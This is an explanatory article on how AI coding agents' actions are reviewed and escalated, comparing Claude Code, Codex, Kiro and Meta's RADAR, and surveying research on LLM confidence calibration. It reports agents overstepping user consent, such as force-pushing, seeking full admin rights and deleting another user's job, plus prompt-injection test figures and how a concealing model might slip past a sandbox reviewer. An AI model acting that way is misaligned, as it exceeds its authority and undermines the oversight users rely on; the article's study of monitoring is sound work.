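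A good reviewer can also fail the test. One with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, reviews 299 harmful actions without a miss only 22% of the time. Even at 0.1%, it passes only 74% of the time.

A limit on misses also doesn't limit the human's workload, since a system that escalates everything meets it. The workload depends on how well the LLM's confidence separates harmful actions from harmless ones. If the threshold that meets the limit escalates 30% of all actions, a person reads about 3,000 out of every 10,000, about 20 of which are harmful. This review costs \$6,000 and prevents up to \$200,000 of harm, provided the person still recognises harmful actions when they make up only one in every 150.

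## The case for routing by verdicts, rules and stakes

Two of the main coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, have no setting for a confidence threshold. Fixed rules decide whole categories of action, a reviewer gives a verdict on the rest, and the system escalates to a person mainly after repeated refusals.

### Stakes can settle a case without a probability

Chow's rule requires the probability of harm, but for some actions that probability hardly affects the decision. Suppose an agent edits a file under version control, so anyone can restore an earlier version. If undoing a bad edit costs \$1 and human review costs \$2, review is never worthwhile, because even an edit certain to be bad costs less to undo than to review.

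At the other extreme, suppose that a leak of source code would cost \$10 million, while a wrongful block still costs \$20 and a look \$2. If the human never errs, asking becomes cheaper than allowing once the probability of harm passes one in five million. A reviewer that answers in whole percentages can't express anything close to that. And if the human lets through a share $m$ of the harmful actions, the cost of asking rises to

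$$\text{ask: } L + p\,m\,H$$

With $m$ at 10% and a 0.1% probability of harm, asking costs \$1,002 and blocking costs \$19.98. Blocking is the cheapest choice whenever the probability of harm is above about one in 56,000. A developer who knows only that a command sends source code to an outside address therefore knows enough to write a rule against it. The 10% figure is a generous assumption about people, given the study of 1,053 paid testers reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

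A rule works only if something recognises that a command belongs to its category. Many shell commands also fall between the two extremes, and the system needs a judgement for those.

### How auto mode sorts actions

Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without review because, as Anthropic explains, the user can inspect the edits later through version control. Users can also write "always allow" rules, but auto mode ignores the broadest of them. A rule that allows every command starting with "python" in effect allows everything, since the agent can write any program and then run it. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had this python rule. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule for shell commands.

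The remaining actions go to the reviewer, whose prompt is a fixed template with three parts that users can edit. The first lists trusted systems, by default only the code repository in use. The second contains more than twenty rules for blocking actions such as mass deletion, disabling logs, searching for usable passwords and pushing changes directly to a shared main branch. The third lists exceptions, such as installing a package the project already declares. The reviewer checks the block rules, then the exceptions, then whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

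In one of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The reviewer should block this because the job might belong to someone else. In another case, a user asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent tried to get a role with full administrative control. In both cases, the reviewer has to compare what the user asked for with what the command would do, but doesn't need to estimate the probability of harm. A colleague who reads the log afterwards can check the comparison.

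In August 2026, when Anthropic announced auto mode as the default for its individual and team plans, it also described "hard denies", which are categories of action that the reviewer should never approve, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To run such a command, a user has to leave auto mode or type it personally. An organisation can also add its own categories.

### What the two passes get wrong

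Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents; 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent understood the task but went further than the user would have approved; and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. The reviewer's fast first pass is set up to err towards blocking, and its second pass re-examines only the actions that the first one flags.

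| | False alarms, real traffic (10,000) | Misses, real overeager actions (52) | Misses, artificial data theft (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second pass can only release actions that the first pass blocked, so it lowers false alarms and raises misses. It cut wrongful blocks from about 850 to 40, but it also released 39 of the artificial thefts that the first pass had stopped, which raised the number of missed thefts from 18 to 57.

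The 17% that Anthropic calls "the honest number" comes from nine misses in 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. All 52 cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample excludes harm that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), the reviewer took this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the reviewer treated that approval as covering later actions too. Anthropic tried to correct this through the prompt but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

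Giving the reviewer better information helped more. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more context, including whether a repository is public and what unsaved work a command would discard. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the revised reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the revised version, so part of the gain may come from the reviewer being stricter.

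### In Codex, the sandbox decides most cases

OpenAI's system, Auto-review, relies more heavily on a fixed boundary. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit within a set folder and run commands without network access. The reviewer sees an action only when the agent asks to cross that boundary. In the illustrative snapshot by Trębacz and colleagues, the 10,000 actions divide as follows:

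| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox, no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, agent continued in a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |

With manual approval, all 720 requests to leave the sandbox would have interrupted someone. Only three reached a person, all after a denial and regardless of how uncertain the reviewer was.

Trębacz and colleagues also ran the reviewer on requests that users had approved themselves. It approved 99.1% of them, so its false alarm rate is about 0.9% if the users were right. It denied 90.3% of artificial overeager actions and missed the other 9.7%. This miss rate isn't comparable to Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic used real cases, which may be harder. On prompt injections, where an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, the reviewer denied 99.3% of attempts to run hostile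 code or send data out. It denied 90.2% when the test also covered deletions and tampering, though the OpenAI researchers often agreed with the reviewer that the extra cases were not serious.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test both products on the same 72 prompt-injection scenarios, running each ten times. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so the reviewer and sandbox together cut successful attacks by about two thirds. No attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. But an average of only 0.09% succeeded against those models without any reviewer, so the result is little evidence of how well auto mode itself works. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the figures.

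OpenAI's advice for reducing excessive reviews follows from this design. *Auto-review* recommends changing the boundary, for example with a narrow rule that allows one test command, before teaching the reviewer to approve routine requests. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) includes some of the company's own rules. They let the agent read pull requests and server logs without review, and they block a public text-sharing site outright.

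The drawback of a boundary is that nobody reviews what happens inside it. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model hiding its intentions could do harm within the sandbox or write a harmless-looking request to leave it.

### Counting refusals

In Codex, as in Claude Code, a refusal goes back to the agent with a reason, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry and takes no human time. People get involved when the agent is refused repeatedly. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, or ends the process if no user is present. Codex interrupts the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row or ten within the last fifty reviews.

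These counts track whether an agent keeps trying things that the reviewer won't approve. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, three independent false alarms in a row would occur about once in 16 million sets of three. Real refusals are not independent, because a blocked agent often tries something similar next. A run of three can therefore also mean that the reviewer keeps wrongly refusing a legitimate task. The user can resolve either situation.

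The second limit differs more between the products. Claude Code's limit is on total refusals in a session, so false alarms alone can reach it in a very long session. At a 0.4% false alarm rate, 5,000 reviewed actions produce twenty refusals. Codex's limit is a refusal rate of one in five over recent reviews, so false alarms don't add up over a long session.

A Codex user can also overrule a denial by selecting the action from a list and approving one retry. The reviewer receives this approval but may still deny the retry if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

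Counting refusals has a serious gap because it misses harmful actions that the reviewer allows. In Anthropic's test, the nine overeager actions that the reviewer missed would all have run without anyone being asked. Confidence thresholds are meant to catch such isolated mistakes, but they work only if the reviewer is less confident when it is wrong.

### The score that Codex started with

OpenAI's reviewer originally returned a risk label (low, medium or high), a risk score from 0 to 100, a rationale and a list of evidence. *Add guardian approval MVP* introduced this design into Codex's public code in early March 2026. Codex approved an action only if the score was below 80, and the label did not affect the decision. If the review failed or took longer than 90 seconds, Codex recorded a score of 100 and refused the action. OpenAI was already revising the design by 9 March, the date of the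 first round of fixes, *guardian initial feedback / tweaks* (Cunningham, 2026).

The first prompt did not define what a score of 80 meant. A later version required a score of 80 or more for any action that clearly causes major destruction or obviously sends out sensitive data, and a low or medium risk rating for any action the user had approved after learning of the concrete danger. The same deletion could therefore get a high score without that approval and a lower one with it, though it would destroy just as much either way. The score combined danger with permission, so it could not serve as a probability of harm.

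By April 2026 the two had separate fields. *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI*, an independent guide, lists a risk level with four values, from low to critical, and a level of user authorization, from unknown to high. It lists no numerical score. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* documents the rule that now applies:

| Risk level | Decision |
|---|---|
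| Low or medium | can proceed when the policy allows it |
| High | needs enough user authorization and no matching deny rule |
| Critical | denied |

OpenAI's documentation gives no reason for the change. A company can now tell from its logs whether a denied action was too dangerous or merely lacked permission. But nobody can rank two "high" actions any more, so a team with time to check only ten has to pick them in some other way.

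### Two systems that use uncertainty

*Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) describes a setting that Amazon launched in November 2026 for its coding agent, Kiro. The user's rules apply first, and a language model reviews whatever they don't cover. It approves actions it considers safe, blocks those it considers unsafe and asks the user when it can't decide. After three blocked actions in a row, Kiro goes back to asking the user.

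During one week of use inside Amazon, rules settled around 70% of actions and the model reviewed the other 30% or so. Of the actions it reviewed, the model handled about 97% without asking the user, sent about 2% to the user and blocked under 1%. It therefore sent roughly 60 of every 10,000 actions to a person. In OpenAI's snapshot, only 3 in 10,000 reached a person, although the two companies may count actions differently.

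Giri and Raina do not explain how the model decides that it is unsure, and they publish no miss rate. We also can't tell whether the 2% contained the dangerous cases. In *GLiDE*'s terms, their method is closer to abstention than to a threshold, because the model can choose "ask the user" as a third answer. An operator who wants more or fewer questions has no number to adjust.

Meta has gone further towards numbers. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe RADAR, which decides whether a proposed code change can enter Meta's codebase without a human reviewer. RADAR applies several checks in turn, and a change has to pass all that apply to it:

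- Fixed rules exclude some code altogether, including open-source code and code subject to financial regulation.
- A machine-learning model predicts how likely the change is to cause an incident in Meta's live services. Only changes below a set percentile of risk continue.
- A language model reads the change and sorts its parts into safe and risky categories. It must report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10, and a single sign of risk disqualifies the change.

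The percentile depends on where the change came from. For changes written by people, only the safest 5% qualify by default. For most AI tools the limit is 20%, and for approved tools with a good safety record it is 50%. RADAR accepts changes from one of Meta's automated refactoring routines only after that routine has gone 60 days without an incident. Approved changes from AI tools also take effect after a delay, so that a person can still object.

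RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Engineers later reversed RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate of other changes, and incidents occurred at a fiftieth of the rate. These comparisons are heavily biased in RADAR's favour because it accepts only changes that already look safe, and Adams and colleagues say the figures are not a causal estimate.

The evidence on the threshold is weaker. Meta relaxed the risk limit from the 25th to the 50th percentile, and the approval rate was 60.31% afterwards. But Adams and colleagues give no earlier approval rate, and their safety figures cover all 535,000 changes together. They don't report the incident rate among the changes that only the looser limit allowed, which would be the most informative figure.

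RADAR also offers little support for self-reported confidence. Meta adjusts the threshold of a separate model that predicts incidents, while the language model's minimum confidence is fixed at 8 out of 10. Adams and colleagues do not report how many changes failed only because they fell below that minimum, so the requirement may add a lot or almost nothing.

### The threshold inside the prompt

*RADAR at Meta* (2026), a commentary for Codex users, argues that Codex should copy the numerical approach. It objects that the reviewer only approves or rejects, with no confidence score for users to adjust. It proposes approving actions automatically above 0.9, escalating them between 0.7 and 0.9, and blocking them below 0.7. These bands make sense only if the number is the probability that the action is safe. If it were confidence in the verdict, an action the reviewer refused with 0.95 confidence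 would be approved automatically.

The objection has merit because a verdict contains a threshold. Auto mode's two passes use the same model and the same input, and their prompts differ only in the final instruction. The first asks for caution and an immediate answer, and the second asks for careful reasoning. From the first pass to the second, false alarms fall from 8.5% to 0.4% and misses on overeager actions rise from 6.6% to 17%. Part of that difference comes from the reasoning itself, but part probably comes from the less cautious instruction, which acts as a threshold written in words. An instruction like "Err on the side of blocking" has no unit, so a hospital can't ask for a setting twice as strict as a hobbyist's. Its effect can also shift when Anthropic changes the model. In the log, an action that the reviewer barely allowed looks the same as one that it allowed without hesitation.

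Defenders of verdicts can answer that the hidden threshold is still measurable. Anthropic and OpenAI ran their reviewers on labelled actions and counted false positives and false negatives, which requires no score. The developer, at least, can change the prompt's wording and measure the error rates again. This is slower than tuning with a score, because each wording needs its own run and gives only one pair of error rates, whereas a single run with scores gives a whole curve.

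They can also answer that the prompt still sets the threshold when the model reports a number. Codex's cut-off of 80 was visible in the code, but the prompt determined which actions scored above it. A model told to give destructive actions at least 80 is in effect being asked for a verdict in the form of a number. Lowering the cut-off to 70 would have had an unpredictable effect, because the prompt never described what deserved a 75.

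This second answer works well against scores the model writes out but less well against token probabilities. Auto mode's first pass answers with a single "yes" or "no", so Anthropic could block an action whenever the probability of "yes" exceeds a threshold such as 20% or 5%, without changing the prompt. Whether that would work better than rewriting the instruction depends on how well those probabilities separate harmful actions from harmless ones, and Anthropic has published nothing on this.

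Disagreement between auto mode's two passes already provides a rough signal of doubt. Of the 57 artificial thefts that got through, the first pass had flagged 39. If Claude Code showed the user every action that the first pass flagged and the second released, the user would see those 39 thefts, but also about 810 harmless actions in every 10,000. A confidence score would be worth adding only if it found the same errors with far fewer interruptions.

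## Whether words, token probabilities or internal states best reveal the reviewer's errors

Sceptics of self-reported confidence start from the fact that a language model works by continuing text. When a reviewer writes "allow, 95% confident", it produces the "95%" in the same way as the "allow", as a likely continuation of the text so far. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, argue that such a model learns how people talk about being sure, but not how accurate those people turn out to be. On the sceptics' view, the written number isn't a measurement, because it doesn't depend on the reviewer's error rate the way a thermometer reading physically depends on the temperature.

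All three authors work for a company that builds the quantitative models they recommend instead, which is a reason to check their argument closely. The argument has a gap, because a number's origin doesn't settle whether it is informative. A model trained on human writing may also have learned which kinds of question people get wrong, and its stated confidence could then be lower on those questions. Vandeventer and colleagues accept that an outside procedure can calibrate the confidence, for instance by fitting a correction to cases with known answers. Routing, though, depends most on how well each signal identifies wrong verdicts.

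### What the stated number is worth

The early evidence was mixed, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues recount. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that models could report well-calibrated confidence under suitable prompts. Its P(True) method asks a model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability of the token "True" as the confidence score. By then, developers were training chat models on human ratings, which can distort token probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that for such models, the confidence they stated could be better calibrated than their token probabilities, though still too high. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2024) compared many ways of asking models for their confidence and found that most produced overconfidence, though less in more capable models.

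*Confidence Bench* put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 frontier models from 2025 and early 2026, three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the models scored worse (higher) than that.

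A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence every time scores 0.24, so some of the five models may have failed to beat that baseline because of low accuracy rather than miscalibrated confidence. Low accuracy doesn't explain Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367, because a model that reports 50% after every answer scores 0.25 however often it is right. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's reported confidences were either close to 25% or above 80%.

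The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, about the same as a human tester who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Opus used the whole confidence scale and was right more often when it stated higher confidence. The sceptics' claim is therefore too broad. But a quarter of the questions were deliberately unanswerable, and recognising such a question is easier than noticing that one has misread a shell command.

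*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 11 models, with a preregistered analysis. The models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%, but the gap depended heavily on difficulty, and the models were underconfident on the easiest tests. In one test, a model guessed the age at which a person would die, given their sex and current minimum age, and stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. For the 1-year range, the stated probability averaged 34.2%, while the true probability, based on American life tables, was 9.6%.

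People are also overconfident on hard cases and underconfident on easy ones. This happens when stated confidence responds only weakly to difficulty. It is a problem for an LLM reviewer because most of an agent's commands are easy. An operator who checks a random sample of them may conclude that a stated confidence of 95% is accurate or even too low, and then rely on it for the few commands where it is far too high.

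Small models are attractive as reviewers because they are fast and cheap, but their stated confidence can be close to useless. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) asked seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters for a percentage after each of 524 trivia answers. On average, 91.7% of the replies gave 95% or more. AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, and what little the scores did to separate right answers from wrong ones came from the few replies below the ceiling. Replacing the percentage with ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain" made things worse, because five of the seven models then got fewer than 5% of the questions right. Cacioli used one short prompt per format and no random sampling, so better prompts may help. Kumaran and colleagues saw a more graded spread of numbers in a model with 27 billion parameters.

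*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports the most favourable result. On 99 trivia questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for a DeepSeek model and 0.937 for a Sonnet model, well above the range that Yona and colleagues found typical, though the DeepSeek figure rests on only about nine wrong answers. P(True) ranked errors slightly better than stated confidence for Sonnet and slightly worse for DeepSeek. For DeepSeek it was also much too low, averaging 78% when 91% of the answers were right. An operator who has tested one signal on one model can't assume the result will hold for another.

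### Where the stated number comes apart from accuracy

Researchers have looked for the reason in models' internal states. As a model processes text, its internal state at each point is a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights fitted to predict some quantity. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, fitted one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence the model would state.

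In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation on new questions and the confidence probe up to 85%. But the two probes' weights were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). The model's activations contain a usable estimate of its accuracy, but the confidence it states seems to depend largely on other information.

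In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.04 means only that the model has no special alignment between the two. Quantities that lie along perpendicular directions can still rise and fall together from one question to the next, and Michael and colleagues found a strong positive relationship between stated confidence and accuracy. The geometry explains how stated confidence and accuracy can diverge, but it doesn't show how often they do.

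Miao and Ungar also compared two ways of asking a model for its confidence. When the model only rated its chance of answering correctly, the internal directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned, with a cosine of up to +0.26. When it solved the problem and rated itself in one reply, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, an effect they call "reasoning contamination". A reviewer that writes its reasons, verdict and confidence together is in the second situation, so a developer could try asking for the confidence rating in a separate call. In the life-expectancy test, however, models trained to reason at length were better calibrated than ordinary chat models, with an expected calibration error of 3.7 points against 15.0 and almost the same accuracy.

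Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced inflated confidence scores to particular components of the model. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly with high confidence, replaced its answer with the correct one, and asked for its confidence again. In some cases the score dropped sharply, so the model had been more confident in its own mistake than in the correct answer. By comparing the activations for the wrong and correct answers in these cases, they found a small circuit in the middle and later layers, containing less than 0.6% of the model's internal connections. Cutting those connections removed 74% to 79% of the model's internal preference for high scores over low ones.

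Both groups then used steering, which changes a model's activations, to correct its stated confidence. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the method of Zhao and colleagues reduced calibration error from 49 to 11 points in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 57 to 2 in a Llama model of the same size, and from 65 to 7 in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Miao and Ungar improved calibration by a factor of four to seven on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Commercial coding agents use much larger reviewers, and neither group tested models of that size.

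Zhao and colleagues adjust every answer in the same way and report calibration error and Brier scores, so much of their gain may come from lowering all the confidence numbers together, which would not help an operator find the wrong verdicts. Miao and Ungar's pipeline reads the internal accuracy estimate for each question and steers the stated number towards it, which should improve the ranking as well. But an operator who can read that estimate could use it directly to route actions and ignore the stated number.

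### Token probabilities before and after reasoning

Token probabilities require less access to the model than activations do, and no extra training. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) compared several token-based confidence scores with several stated by the models themselves, across models and tasks, and found the token-based scores significantly better at both calibration and ranking.

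*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to action review because it tested models on classifying text as safe or unsafe. The Apple researchers set each threshold so that a classifier flagged at most 1% of the safe texts, then counted how many unsafe ones it caught. The table gives the averages over nine datasets for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model.

| Signal | Model answers at once | Model reasons first |
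|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

When the model answered at once, stated confidence caught nothing on five of the nine datasets. The two scores had an average rank correlation above 0.8, so a large difference in how they ranked the texts doesn't explain this. Chegini and colleagues point to the small number of distinct values the model writes. If 3% of the safe texts all get the highest score, the operator can flag that 3% or nothing, and no threshold gives 1%. An operator with a strict limit on interruptions would have the same problem.

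Reasoning usually made the classifiers more accurate overall, but, as the first row shows, it nearly halved what the token probability could catch at this strict setting. In a Llama model fine-tuned for safety classification, the share caught fell from 40.0% to 13.8%. Reasoning pushed the probabilities towards 0 and 1, including those of wrong answers. For one harmless message, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% at the start of the reasoning to 99% at the end.

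The cause lies in what the token probability is conditional on. Let $r$ be a piece of reasoning that the reviewer might write about an action. Its overall probability of blocking the action is

$$p(\text{block} \mid \text{action}) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid \text{action}) \; p(\text{block} \mid \text{action}, r)$$

A program that reads the verdict token's probability after one piece of reasoning $r$ measures only the probability of the verdict given that $r$. If the reasoning ends with "so this command should not run", the next word is almost certain, however doubtful the case was. Suppose the reviewer's reasoning leads to a block seven times in ten. Its overall probability of blocking is then about 70%, but the token probability after any one piece of reasoning will be near 100% for whichever verdict that reasoning reached.

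*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) measured this effect by having gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, judge factual claims against evidence. The model wrote out its reasoning, then chose one of four verdicts, including "conflicting". Over 279 responses, the median probability of the chosen verdict was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. In 57 of them, the model took a side although the evidence was labelled as conflicting, and "conflicting" was never among the twenty most likely tokens. No threshold on this probability could have separated these errors from the correct verdicts.

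The service Xu used for the main experiment did not provide token probabilities, so Xu had to make this measurement on another service with the same model and prompt. The two services returned different verdicts on 22% of the cases, so an operator who fits a threshold on one service can't assume that it holds on another.

One remedy is to sample several pieces of reasoning and average the verdict probabilities, as *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) does for a judge that checks solutions step by step. This estimates the whole sum in the formula. But it takes as much computation as running the reviewer repeatedly, and if every probability is close to 0 or 1, the average is little more than a vote count.

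The remedy that takes less compute is to read the token probability before the model reasons. Chegini and colleagues averaged this direct score with the score after reasoning. On CovidQA, a test of spotting answers that the source text does not support, the average caught 79.2% of those answers at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 70.6% for the reasoned score and 26.6% for the direct one. A token probability would therefore be informative in the one-word first pass of Claude Code's auto mode, but it would probably always be close to 0 or 1 after the written reasoning of the second pass.

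### Repeated runs, panels and probes

The remaining signals need either more runs or more access to the model. Access often determines which signals can be used, since most companies that sell frontier models don't expose token probabilities, let alone activations.

| Signal | What it needs | Cost per verdict | Calibration | Ranking of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | any model | a few extra tokens | usually too high, worst on hard cases | near chance in small models, good in some large ones |
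| Token probability | a provider that exposes it | almost nothing | differs by model | often better than words, poor after written reasoning |
| Repeated runs | any model | often ten runs | too high when the same error recurs | good only if errors vary between runs |
| Panel of judges | several judges | one run for each judge | coarse, with few possible values | misses errors the judges share |
| Internal probe | activations and labelled verdicts | almost nothing once trained | good on hard data, too low on easy data | best on familiar data, unreliable elsewhere |

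*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compared several confidence measures on one small model, Gemma 3 4B, using 1,000 trivia questions. AUROC was 0.55 for the model's stated confidence, 0.70 for a score based on token probabilities and 0.81 for a probe of its internal states. A score from ten repeated runs reached 0.999, but it was calculated by counting how many of the ten answers matched the answer key. An operator reviewing a live command has no key and can count only how often the runs agree.

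Agreement is a weaker signal. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), it had a correlation of 0.31 with correctness when GPT-4.1 mini answered 50 graduate-level science questions, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). With so few questions, these differences could be due to chance. On 50 competition mathematics problems, all three signals were weak, and the model gave a readable stated confidence on only three problems. The paper concludes that none of the signals is reliable enough to use alone in deciding when a model should abstain.

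A panel can catch errors that one judge repeats, provided the other judges don't make them too. Xu examined 27 cases in which a panel of three judges wrongly took a side on conflicting evidence. All three judges agreed in 14 of these cases, and one dissented in the other 13. Sending every split vote to a person would have caught about half of these errors. Xu also tried letting any vote for "conflicting" decide the case. This cut the share of conflicting claims on which the panel took a side from 18.7% to 10.0%, but accuracy on the clear-cut claims fell from 78% to 67%.

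Probes have the strongest results when their training data match the task. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on about 23,000 judged pairs of answers. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge, calibration error on questions with objectively correct answers was 2.5 points for the probe, 13.1 for stated confidence and 20.8 for ten repeated runs. The judge evidently repeated many of its mistakes across runs. On RewardBench, an easier set that the probes had not been trained on, the order reversed. For a smaller Llama judge, calibration error was 14.5 points for the probe, which was too cautious, and only 3.8 for stated confidence. A judge that always states high confidence looks well calibrated when it is nearly always right.

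In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) asked how many of the errors people would catch if they could check only 5% of the outputs. Three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters solved mathematics problems and then judged their own solutions with a "yes" or "no". The researchers ranked the solutions by the probability of "yes" and, separately, by the output of a probe that read the model's activations at the same point.

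The probe found more errors than the token probability in all six combinations of model and dataset. For Gemma 3 12B on school-level problems, it found 48.7% of the errors, compared with 26.3% for the token probability. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 22.7% and 12.0%. Llama was wrong on 17.8% of the problems, so even a perfect ranking could have put only 28% of its errors into a 5% sample. With the probe, 14.5% of the unchecked solutions were still wrong, compared with 16.5% with the token probability.

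AUROC would have hidden part of this difference. For Qwen2.5 7B on the school-level problems, the token probability had an AUROC of 0.87 and the probe 0.86, but at a 5% budget the probe found 40% of the errors and the token probability 31%. Gulati and Wunder prove that, for a given error rate, AUROC depends only on the average share of errors found across all budgets from 0% to 100%. AUROC therefore gives performance at an 80% budget as much weight as performance at 5%, even though no operator of a busy agent will have people check 80% of its actions.

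The probes mostly lost their advantage when conditions changed. Gulati and Wunder trained each probe on one mathematics dataset and tested it on the other, which also differed in numerical precision and permitted length. AUROC fell in all six tests, and the plain token probability beat the transferred probe in five. In the worst case, AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.60, while a simple detector using only surface features, such as solution length and digit count, reached 0.77. A probe trained on last quarter's commands could fail in the same way when an agent starts using new tools, and the operator would have to label fresh cases to find out.

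### What recalibration can and cannot repair

Defenders of self-reported confidence reply that an operator can fix a bad scale. The simplest fix, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of every confidence $c$ by a constant $T$, which the operator fits on past verdicts with known outcomes:

$$c' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\ell/T}}, \qquad \ell = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

With $T = 3$, stated confidences of 99%, 97% and 90% become 82%, 76% and 68%. If the new values match the observed accuracies, the reviewer is now calibrated. But any strictly increasing function keeps the verdicts in the same order, so AUROC is unchanged, and an operator with time to check only the 5% of actions with the lowest confidence will check the same ones.

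A common correction sorts verdicts into bins and replaces each confidence score with the accuracy of its bin, so verdicts in the same bin now tie even if their original scores differed. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* found that this kind of correction harmed ranking. For the small models in Cacioli's trivia test, the scores are too similar even before correction. If nine in ten replies give almost the same number, no correction can recover the differences between those cases.

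A correction can improve the ranking if it uses information beyond the stated confidence. Suppose that when a reviewer states 95% confidence, it is right 99.9% of the time on file edits and 70% of the time on database commands. Correcting the two groups separately ranks the database commands below the file edits, which a single correction curve for both could not do. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) automates this idea with a method called XConf, which looks up the 50 most similar past tasks on which the model stated a similar confidence and calculates how often it succeeded. XConf then shows the model that record, asks for a revised number and averages the two.

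Across nine benchmarks and four models, XConf ranked errors at least as well as ten repeated runs in 23 of 24 comparisons, while generating each answer only once. On agent tasks, dropping the 10% of attempts with the lowest confidence raised the success rate by up to 8.7 points. XConf would work with a closed model because it needs neither token probabilities nor activations, but it does need past cases whose outcomes someone has checked.

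The more ambitious reply is to train the model to state better numbers. In one such method the model earns a reward of

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. The second term is the Brier penalty, which favours honest numbers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, tested this on Qwen3-8B, trained on mathematics problems. They also added an earlier stage that fine-tunes the model on examples with the full range of confidence values.

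| Training | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other subjects | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.66 | 34 points | 47 points |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.73 | 0.64 | 32 points | 52 points |
| Fine-tuning on confidence examples | 0.80 | 0.61 | 14 points | 25 points |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 0.82 | 0.69 | 14 points | 31 points |
| Fine-tuning, then reward with Brier penalty | 0.86 | 0.71 | 9 points | 18 points |

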